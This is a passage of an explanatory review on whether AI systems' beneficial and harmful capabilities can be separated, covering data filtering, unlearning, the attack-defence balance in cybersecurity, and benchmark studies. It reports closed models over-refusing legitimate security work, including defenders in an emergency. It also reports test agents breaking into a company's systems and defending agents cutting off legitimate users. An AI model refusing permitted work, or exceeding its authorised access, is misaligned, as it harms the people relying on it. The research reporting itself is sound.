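The other limitation is that their tests of harmless biology covered school and college courses but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. That is a reasonable way to check for damage to unrelated knowledge, but the tests would have missed a loss in virology, which is where a filter would do the most damage to vaccine research.

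### Biological models without viruses

Developers of specialised biological models, which learn from gene or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already leave out some data as a safeguard. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. The concern, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, is that data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

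Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models on data with and without viral proteins to measure the effect of excluding them. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers had the models predict which mutations would impair a protein, and compared the predicted ranking with laboratory measurements.

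| Proteins | Gain in correlation, all data | Gain in correlation, no viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved practically as much on non-viral proteins as the models trained on all the data, but only 36% as much on viral proteins (95% confidence interval, 13% to 60%). This also bears on the claim that beneficial and harmful capabilities improve at equal rates. On this scale, the two abilities improved at similar rates when the training data included viruses, but non-viral performance improved about three times as fast as viral performance when it didn't. If similar rates elsewhere also depend on what data developers choose to include, they are not a fixed property of AI.

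The effect on individual virus families differed widely from this average, however. In the largest models, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.34 for retroviruses and by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering hurt most on the families where the unfiltered models did best, and those models did best on retroviruses. A small drop may therefore mean that the unfiltered model had little skill to lose, that the filter worked poorly, or both. Maiwald and colleagues also caution that they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

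Narrower exclusions mostly affected only the viral families that the researchers left out, which helps a developer who wants to exclude a few dangerous families and keep the rest. But excluding a family does not separate beneficial from harmful uses within it. Predicting how a virus may mutate can help someone update a vaccine or evade one, so vaccine researchers who study an excluded family lose the model's help too.

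One answer is to build two versions and give the full one only to people with a legitimate need. Training a separate model for every combination of subjects is very expensive, so Roland and colleagues looked for a way to get them all from one training run. Each layer of their network has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

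where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only about half the time. Much of the virology therefore ends up in the module, and switching that module off takes most of it away.

Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching modules off worked about as well as training separate filtered models. It worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. The filtered model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the full model had after 85% of its training,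 compared with 60% for the modular model.

In terms of compute, those figures correspond to slowdowns of only about 1.2 and 1.7 times. They are hard to compare with Rathi and Radford's, because half of the unwanted text reached the models unlabelled. Each subject also made up only about a quarter of one per cent of the data, so even the full model probably learned little about it. But the figures show how much the apparent success of a separation depends on how common the subject is in the data and how well the developer labels the text about it.

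### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering, since a developer could apply it to a finished model without paying for another training run. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the hazard questions, also presented an early unlearning method that reduced scores on them to chance and left general knowledge almost untouched. But the test shared a weakness with several of the filtering experiments, because it measured beneficial capabilities mainly on subjects far from the hazard.

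Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested the harder case, in which the same concept has good and bad uses. They collected 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). One example in each pair uses the concept harmfully and the other uses it harmlessly. They trained several models on both halves and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. An AI judge scored the answers for harmfulness and for helpfulness, and the difference between the average scores is the separation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with two of the methods:

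| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the harmful examples, removed most of the harmful behaviour but also most of the helpfulness. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful examples while trying to preserve it on harmless ones. It had the best separation of the four methods on this model, but only half that of a model that was never trained on the harmful examples. This supports filtering over unlearning, at least with these four methods. In another family of models, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion, so the gap may narrow with size.

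The last row of the table is weaker evidence for separability than it seems. The model trained only on harmless examples started as an ordinary Llama model, which had already been trained on a vast amount of text. It may still be able to write a phishing email even if it doesn't. Kale and Harris measured mainly behaviour, which depends on both capability and propensity, so a low harmfulness score could reflect a change in either. Different AI models also wrote the two halves of each pair, so a model could have told them apart partly by style.

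Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to design an unlearning method that could not damage a model's useful capabilities. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ronchetti recorded the directions that harmless questions use and let unlearning change the model only in directions at right angles to those. If the columns of V are the protected directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the method multiplies every change ΔW to the model's weights by (I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. For any input h that is a combination of the protected directions, VVᵀh = h, so ΔW(I − VVᵀ)h = 0 and the change has no effect on h.

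In the layers that Ronchetti changed, 95% of the activity on harmless questions used an average of 8% of the dimensions, which left plenty of room for changes elsewhere. The models kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matched harmless questions. But the hazardous knowledge mostly survived in one of the two models for which Ronchetti gives scores. On WMDP's cyber questions, Gemma fell from 41.1% to 39.1% and Granite from 38.4% to 31.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Gemma lost about an eighth of its score above chance and Granite lost about half.

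The small drop in Gemma could mean that much of its hazardous knowledge uses the same directions as its useful knowledge, so protecting one also protects the other. It could also mean that the method is not very good at finding the hazardous part. Both models have only about 3 to 4 billion parameters and started with modest scores, so the results do not show which explanation is correct.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues against erasing dual-use knowledge from models because doing so also damages valuable science. It instead proposes marking hazardous sentences during training so that the model learns to refuse questions about them. Such a model would keep both the beneficial and harmful capabilities, so even complete success would not refute the claim that they are inseparable.

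Any of these separations may fail once outsiders can modify a model. Filtering has held up better than unlearning, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that actively suppressing a subject throughout pretraining can hold up better than filtering.

### Facts and skills

A model can also use a fact it never learned if it is given a text containing that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers and asked their models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still understand and use facts they had not learned.

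How much this matters depends on the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a dangerous fact with a search tool, a person usually can too, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when the documents are hard to understand or many of them must be combined. A filtered model that is otherwise very capable would be good at both tasks, and would get better as its general ability improved. A company that runs the model on its own computers can, however, control what the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version with access to a restricted library, which would restore the benefit only for them.

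The result also helps reconcile this case with the argument from general ability. Designing a dangerous virus, for example, would require both specialised facts and general skills such as reasoning and planning. Filtering can remove many of the facts but is meant to leave the general skills intact, because nearly all of the benefits depend on them. The more a harmful capability consists of facts that are hard to find elsewhere, the more filtering should reduce it.

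O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents. Filtering has worked less well on behavioural tendencies. In earlier studies they discuss, filtering toxic text sometimes left models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

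Skills such as programming are likely to be harder to separate into beneficial and harmful parts than facts are. A fact about a particular virus may appear in a few hundred papers, but a model can learn to trace what a program does, and notice where it goes wrong, from almost any code. Filtering every hacking manual out of the training data would leave most of that skill in place, and filtering out the code would remove the model's ability to program along with its ability to hack. Mythos Preview, which became good at cyberattacks without special training for them, fits this pattern.

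Roland and colleagues came closest to testing the point, but their cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the core of the model learned from ordinary code in most programming languages. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting papers about security. They did not test whether it also became worse at breaking into computer systems, and a model of that size probably could not have done so anyway. They acknowledge that when a wanted and an unwanted capability overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

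Filtering the pretraining data does not control what a model learns in later training. When a model practises on programming tasks that a computer can check, it can learn things from its own attempts that were never in that data. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training would strengthen or erode their separation, and Rathi and Radford's later training was limited to answering questions and following instructions. To keep a model from learning to attack software, a developer would have to choose its practice tasks as carefully as its pretraining data. The developer could try training it to repair flaws but never to exploit them, although practice at repair might well improve its attacks too.

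## The cases that harm outruns benefit, or benefit outruns harm

Even if nobody can build a model with only beneficial or only harmful capabilities, benefit and harm may grow at different rates. Some researchers expect harm to grow faster as AI improves, and others expect benefit to grow faster or harm to reach limits. Most of the detailed arguments concern cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders work on the same software.

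### Why attackers might gain more

Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that attackers need to succeed only once, so defenders have to secure the whole system. Suppose a company's network has 100 entry points and the company secures each one with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one entry point is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Cutting the failure rate tenfold still leaves a chance of almost 10%.

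But that advantage is older than AI. It explains why attack is easier than defence at a given level of skill, but not why better AI would widen the gap. Withers gives several reasons why it might, starting with cost. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. The strongest AI models do better the longer they run, but longer runs cost more. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000, a company with 5,000 programs needs $5 million to search them all, while an attacker can pick five and spend $5,000.

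Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. An AI agent that breaks in only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A repair agent that works 95% of the time is much less useful to a hospital, which can't let it break one system in 20.

Labour is another limit that AI could remove. According to Withers, the most sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why Russian cyberattacks played only a modest role in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit, so extra capacity could lead directly to more attacks.

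A small group can also do damage far out of proportion to its size. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which Withers lists among Russia's cyberattacks, first hit Ukrainian businesses and then spread worldwide, causing over $10 billion in damage. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that AI could make such rare expertise widely available and give average criminals an outsized advantage.

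Many benefits, by contrast, need other people's approval and cooperation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Criminals don't wait for regulators, but defenders often have to wait because testing and installing a repair takes time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models security flaws as a queue awaiting repair, and finds that exposure grows substantially if AI speeds up attackers but not defenders.

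Using AI for beneficial work can itself create openings. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm's risk of a breach as

p = αᵝ/(αᵝ + d),

where α is how widely the firm deploys AI, d is its level of defence, and β is how fast the number of openings grows with deployment. If β is 1, a firm that doubles both deployment and defence keeps the same risk. If β is 1.5, it needs 2.8 times the defence. The paper uses 1 as its baseline but argues that the true value may be higher, because an attacker can concentrate on one entry point and the defender can't.

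Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reviewed how attackers and defenders were using AI. They found that AI had influenced attack more than defence, partly because organisations seldom used it to repair flaws. But most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research, whereas those on people, such as phishing, were already common. They expected attackers to gain more in the short term but thought a coordinated effort could eventually favour defenders.

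### Training on what a computer can check

Training methods may also favour attack. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check success easily and reliably. Withers argues that cyberattacks suit the method well because a computer can often test at scale whether a model has found and exploited a flaw.

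The difference is partly logical, as the blogger hsaghir (2026) explains. One working attack shows that a system has a flaw, but no single test can show that defenders have caught every threat, because that is a claim about all possible attacks. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026), from the commercial analyst firm Futurum Group, goes further and argues that defence has no equivalent automatic check.

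Research on training AI defenders supports much of this. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that a defender almost never knows the full state of its network, that attackers and users keep changing their behaviour, and that security goals are hard to turn into a single number. Training also needs a realistic simulator, since a company can't let an agent learn by making mistakes on a network it relies on. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that an agent trained on penalties for break-ins has less to learn from as it improves, because fewer break-ins occur. Attackers can have a similar problem, because a more successful attacker knocks its target offline more often and loses practice time.

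Attacks are not always easy to check, either. *Antiproof* (2026) points out that the most common automatic checks detect errors in how a program uses memory, and that some other kinds of flaw have no reliable check. When a check does find something, an expert still has to judge whether a real attacker could use it.

AI that is better at attack can also provide some of the checks that defence lacks. A patch may block one attack without fixing the flaw behind it. *P2Patch* (2026) presents a repair system that addresses this problem by looking for a different working attack on the same flaw after each patch. If it finds one, the patch needs revision. Failing to find one does not prove that the patch is sound, but the test is automatic and becomes stricter as AI gets better at attack.

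Some programs can be formally verified, which is a stronger check than testing. A computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, such as the absence of one kind of flaw. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic proofs that a repair neither creates new security problems nor breaks the program. A proof can cover every possible input, so it can establish general claims that testing can't. But it covers only properties that someone has stated precisely, and "the network is secure" is not precise enough.

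The automatic-checking argument also does not separate harmful tasks from beneficial ones. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Hacking is often easy to verify, but so are mathematics and much of programming. Pathogen and medicine designs are both hard to verify. Automatic checking is therefore a good reason to expect hacking to improve faster than network defence, but a poor one to expect harm in general to outpace benefit.

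### What might hold harm back

Serious harm often requires much more than skill. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes a method, materials and laboratory experience. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of working out the method, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. If these are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.2%. An AI system that made the method certain would raise this to 1%, and further improvement at designing methods would add nothing. A fivefold increase is still serious, and the 1% limit would rise if AI also helped with the laboratory work. Researchers have begun to test whether it does in trials with people.

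The same arithmetic applies to benefits. A medicine has to pass trials and reach patients, so even perfect drug design would save only some of the time. The balance depends on which side relies more on steps that AI cannot help with. Harm may outrun benefit in biosecurity, since Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

In cybersecurity, AI also gives defenders some advantages. Withers notes that AI can monitor an entire network and respond at the speed of an automated attack. Defenders can also pool data about threats, which attackers often can't do because they work in secret. Sharing weakens the argument from cost too, because a software maker can pay for one thorough search for flaws and send the fixes to every customer. Withers judged in 2025 that AI would tend to favour defenders slightly. The report gives more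 space to the attackers' case because a shift in their favour would be so damaging, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found attack and defence nearly equal in contests where defenders had to keep their services running.

The historical evidence is less reassuring. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, and debate over this claim has centred on a graph of death rates in conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the graph has no apparent long-run trend, but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, a weapon that made attack very easy might cause few deaths if everyone were afraid to start a war.

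Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle and the assumption that existing institutions are fixed. For example, they think an analysis that notes how slow clinical trials are should go on to ask how to make drug testing faster.

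In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades because each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more emphasis on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that trying to stop models from spreading depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society.

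None of this is a forecast that benefit will outrun harm. The position of Kapoor and colleagues is better evidence that societies could hold harm back than that they will. Slow institutions delay benefits as well as harms, and may delay benefits more, because criminals don't need an institution's approval. Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected kind of defence today.

### How growth can favour attackers first and defenders later

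Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the change can favour either side, depending on how much they have already invested. Their analysis applies to AI because a better tool for finding flaws has much the same effect as more effort spent looking for them.

Their cybersecurity model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. A flaw that the attacker has found is then still open with probability (N − D)/N. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

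A × (N − D)/N.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the model gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | Over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling both sides' effort from 2 to 4 raises the expected number of zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4, but doubling it from 5 to 10 cuts the number from 2.5 to zero. At low effort, the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. At high effort, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. The expected number rises and then falls even if the attacker puts in twice as much effort as the defender. It is 3.2 when the defender finds two of the ten flaws, 5 when it finds five, 2 when it finds eight, and zero when it finds all ten.

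The last column of the table follows from the same assumptions. If each side finds exactly n of the ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-day only if both find the same n. The chance of that is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose n flaws from ten. This column matters most to a defender whom a single flaw could ruin, and it stays at 90% or above until the defender has found all ten. Extra effort can therefore reduce the number of flaws the attacker can choose from long before it makes a break-in unlikely.

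Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are jointly enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

They argue that ground invasions fit the conditions too. In the Second World War, France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, covered only part of its eastern border, and Germany took advantage of this. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have been able to fortify the rest, leaving Germany fewer gaps to use.

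Missile attacks on a ship probably do not fit. Suppose each interceptor has probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has probability Q of hitting the ship. If defenders share D interceptors evenly among A missiles, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose the defender has one interceptor per missile, each interceptor stops its missile with probability P = 0.8, and a missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q = 0.5. Then 10 missiles produce one hit on average, and 100 produce ten. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can surround the ship with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is feasible because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

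Whether defenders can find every flaw in software depends largely on how many there are. If there are 1,000 flaws instead of ten, and each side goes from finding five to finding ten, the expected number of zero-days rises from 4.98 to 9.9. Further growth keeps favouring the attacker until each side has found 500. Withers thinks complex software, as currently written, has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) proves that code can contain infinitely many flaws, but the proof uses a program built for the purpose, and the paper notes that infinite flaws do not imply unlimited exploitation.

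New software also adds new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, although it may also help people design safer products. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

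One way to estimate where software now stands is to measure the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders also find. In the model this share is D/N, and with equal effort the turning point comes when it reaches one half. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite work by Eric Rescorla and by the research organisation RAND suggesting that such rediscovery was rare, which would put software well before the turning point. That evidence is from 2017 or earlier, though, and attackers and defenders may now find the same flaws more often if they use similar AI tools. In the extreme case where both find the same five flaws out of ten, the attacker has no zero-days instead of an expected 2.5.

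The model also treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it, and it has only one round. Under other assumptions, attackers can keep the advantage for longer. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI also makes the defender's AI less effective, and this effect grows with the defender's investment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lets both sides build up their capabilities over time and finds that the attacker's advantage in causing system-wide failures compounds. These results show that a later shift towards defence is not guaranteed. They can't show how likely it is, because that depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as the number of undiscovered flaws.

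### Building defences first

If growth in AI capabilities favours attackers at first, defenders may be able to avoid the worst harm by acting early. Withers recommends investing in AI research that helps defence more than attack, and Guo and colleagues recommend giving defenders early access to new models.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how a defender could face less danger by improving before the attacker does. Suppose there are ten flaws, and the defender's effort rises from 2 to 8 while the attacker's stays at 2. The expected number of zero-days falls from 1.6 to 0.4, then returns to 1.6 if the attacker catches up. If both sides advance together instead, the number also ends at 1.6, but it peaks at 2.5 along the way.

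Defensive research may also help attackers, since both sides look for the same flaws. Bengio and colleagues warn that its effect on the balance between attack and defense may be unpredictable. Measures such as faster patching and better backups carry less of this risk because they are of little use to an attacker.

A head start also helps only the defenders who use it. The firms in Mosk's study of Project Glasswing had the staff and early access to repair their own products. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, and these may still be running the old software when attackers get an equally good model.

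### Where the two views part

People can agree on how fast AI skills are growing and still disagree about whether harm will outrun benefit. Suppose harmful and beneficial capabilities both double every year, but a new skill takes six months to cause harm and five years to produce benefits. Today's harms then reflect about 71% of the current level of skill, and today's benefits only about 3%. Harm is far ahead even though both are growing at the same rate. If the skills stopped improving, harms would level off after six months, while benefits would keep growing for five years.

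The delay between a new AI capability and its effects probably differs a great deal between fields. An attacker can use a new hacking skill almost at once, whereas a biological attack needs materials and laboratory work. A programmer can use a better coding tool the same day, but a patient may wait a decade for a new drug. Harm could therefore lead in one field and benefit in another, even if one general ability drives all these skills.

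Testing AI systems on both attacking and repairing the same software can help settle the separate disagreement over whether the skills themselves grow equally. If the automatic-checking argument is right, attack skills should grow faster than defence skills where defence is hard to score, but the gap should be smaller for repairs that a computer can test with fresh attacks.

The views also differ on whether harm eventually stops rising. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, successful attacks can become rarer even as attackers improve, because defenders have closed most of the openings. A fall in attacks would therefore not be evidence that harmful capability had stopped growing. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, successful attacks may never become rarer, and harm would level off only when attackers ran short of something else, such as targets worth attacking.

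## Whether attack and defence in software improve at the same rate

Software security is the best place to test whether beneficial and harmful skills grow together, because researchers can ask a model to find, exploit or repair the same flaw. A computer can check much of the result. An attack should work on the flawed program and fail on a properly repaired one, and a good repair should stop the attack without breaking the program. Biology has no comparable check, because no one can safely test whether a pathogen designed by a model works. Public lists of known flaws, patches and reports of break-ins also help show how people use these skills outside the laboratory.

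Giving several generations of models the same software flaws to exploit and repair would directly test whether attack and defence improve at the same rate. The time horizons described earlier don't test this directly, because they compare cyber skills with software skills in general. Most other studies measure attack and defence at a single moment, so they can show which one a model is better at but not which is improving faster.

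Firefox provides a rough comparison of attack and defence over time. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the browser into working attacks about 90 times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. On defence, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the early-access programme for Mythos Preview, reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

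Both results improved enormously. Attack seems to have improved more, but the comparison is only weak evidence that it was growing faster. Ratios exaggerate growth from near zero, which is where the attack figure started. Mozilla also can't find more flaws than Firefox contains, its engineers did part of the work, and they may have searched harder the second time. The comparison does fit Anthropic's observation that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws but can't exploit them as well as Mythos Preview can.

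### Contests between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI*, the October 2025 study of contests mentioned earlier, tested AI agents at attack and defence in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each team had to protect its own computer while trying to break into the other's. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent started with only the address of its target.

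| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw almost twice as often as attackers got in, and a gap that large would occur about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. The advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, and some of those changes cut off legitimate users.

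The remaining 4.3-percentage-point lead for attackers was not statistically significant. With only 46 teams, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 13.6-point lead for defenders to a 22.3-point lead for attackers, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage for either side.

Patching a flaw also did not clearly protect a team. According to the published match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. Some of the break-ins on patched machines may have happened before the patch, and a machine with obvious flaws is easier both to patch and to attack. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat a patch as a successful defence.

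The strictest measure, which requires keeping the attacker out, credits the defender even when the attacker was too slow or unskilled to get in. A better attacker would therefore lower the defender's score even if the defender hadn't changed. The time limit probably helped defenders on this measure, because an attack usually takes several steps. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine, and 12 of the 23 matches ended in a draw. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents.

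The researchers present these results as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers, though they don't claim that the results apply to companies that have old systems and repair them slowly. Because every agent used the same 2025 model, the study can't show whether attack or defence is improving faster. It does show that whether attackers or defenders appear to win depends on what counts as a successful defence.

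The need to keep services running also limits how freely defenders can use AI outside contests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the views of Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Like Withers, Chismon points out that defenders can tolerate far fewer errors than attackers can. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. On this view, attackers could benefit more from AI in the short term even if models were equally good at attack and defence.

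### Skill at safe and risky requests

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten much newer models on 430 tasks, each based on a known flaw in a program. Every task had three phases, and the models started each one afresh:

- Security analysis: find a flaw and explain it.
- Proof of concept: given a description of the flaw, demonstrate that it is real, for example by making the program crash.
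- Exploit: given the same description, produce a working attack that achieves something harmful, such as retrieving private information.

Some proofs of concept are nearly harmless and others are almost finished attacks, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would need less work to become a usable attack. A score of 1 means the proof of concept only shows that the flaw can be reached, and doing harm with it would take major new research. A score of 4 means it already causes harm or would after trivial changes. Saebo and colleagues counted proofs of concept scored 1 or 2 as safe, along with all security analysis, and those scored 3 or 4 as risky, along with all exploits. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

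The line between safe and risky is partly a matter of judgement. When two experts scored the same proof of concept, they gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they put it on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. Saebo and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted real danger by giving two models a finished proof of concept and asking them for a full attack. Proofs of concept with a score of 4 raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and the other's from 21 to 26. With a score of 3, the two models' successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18 out of 24.

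The three open-weight models among the ten hardly ever refused. On the 401 requests whose answers the researchers could check automatically, these models succeeded on 61.9% to 68.2% of safe requests and 59.3% to 63.6% of risky ones.

Those similar percentages do not prove equal skill at beneficial and harmful work, because each score also depends on how hard the tasks were. Of the 239 safe requests with checkable answers, 190 were for security analysis, in which the model had to find a flaw that nobody had described to it. In all 162 risky ones, the model already had a description of the flaw and had to build something that worked. The programs also differed, with one collection of memory errors supplying 70 of the checkable analysis requests and none of the risky ones. Choosing harder programs for the risky requests would have lowered those scores without any change in the models.

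The benchmark also doesn't test repairs. Most of its safe requests ask a model to find a flaw, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The results therefore show that three capable models can both find and exploit flaws, but not whether they can repair them equally well. With only three models and similar scores, the results also can't show how closely skill at finding flaws is associated with skill at exploiting them.

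### What refusals hide and what they cost

The other seven models were closed, meaning that users could reach them only through the developer's service. Five of them refused every risky request, so their success rate of zero doesn't measure what they could do.

Two of the five, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, also tried AISI's hardest cyber range with their cyber safeguards turned off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Both models scored zero on CyberDualEval, so anyone using those scores to track progress would have missed a major advance in attack capability.

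Saebo and colleagues found that 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the provider's content filters, which are separate from the models. Some of these filters passed the request to a different model. In 12 cases, a model had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal. Such refusals don't affect the inseparability version, which concerns capability, but they matter for the real-world version because they can keep attackers from using a model while leaving it available for beneficial work.

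The five models that refused every risky request also refused 28% to 62% of safe ones. GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests. It carried out 425 of the 430 security analyses but refused all 157 low-risk proofs of concept, so a simple rule that allowed analysis and blocked everything else would have done slightly better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused the most safe requests, including about half of the analyses, though it succeeded 78.1% of the time when it did help.

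The two closed models that carried out some risky requests were also poor at distinguishing them from safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the high-risk ones (75.8%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk ones and 13% of the high-risk ones. Saebo and colleagues ran each test only once, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large across hundreds of requests.

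Giving a legitimate reason for a request didn't reliably help. On a set of 50 tasks, the researchers added an explanation to each request, such as "I work on this software's security team." Opus 5.5 then carried out fewer safe requests, whichever explanation they used, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. A filter can't verify what users write about themselves, so it can't accept explanations from honest defenders without also accepting false ones from attackers.

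These refusals can matter in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models on its own machines. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, so strict refusals may keep the strongest models from them only until open-weight models catch up. In the meantime, defenders lose much of the benefit of the strongest models.

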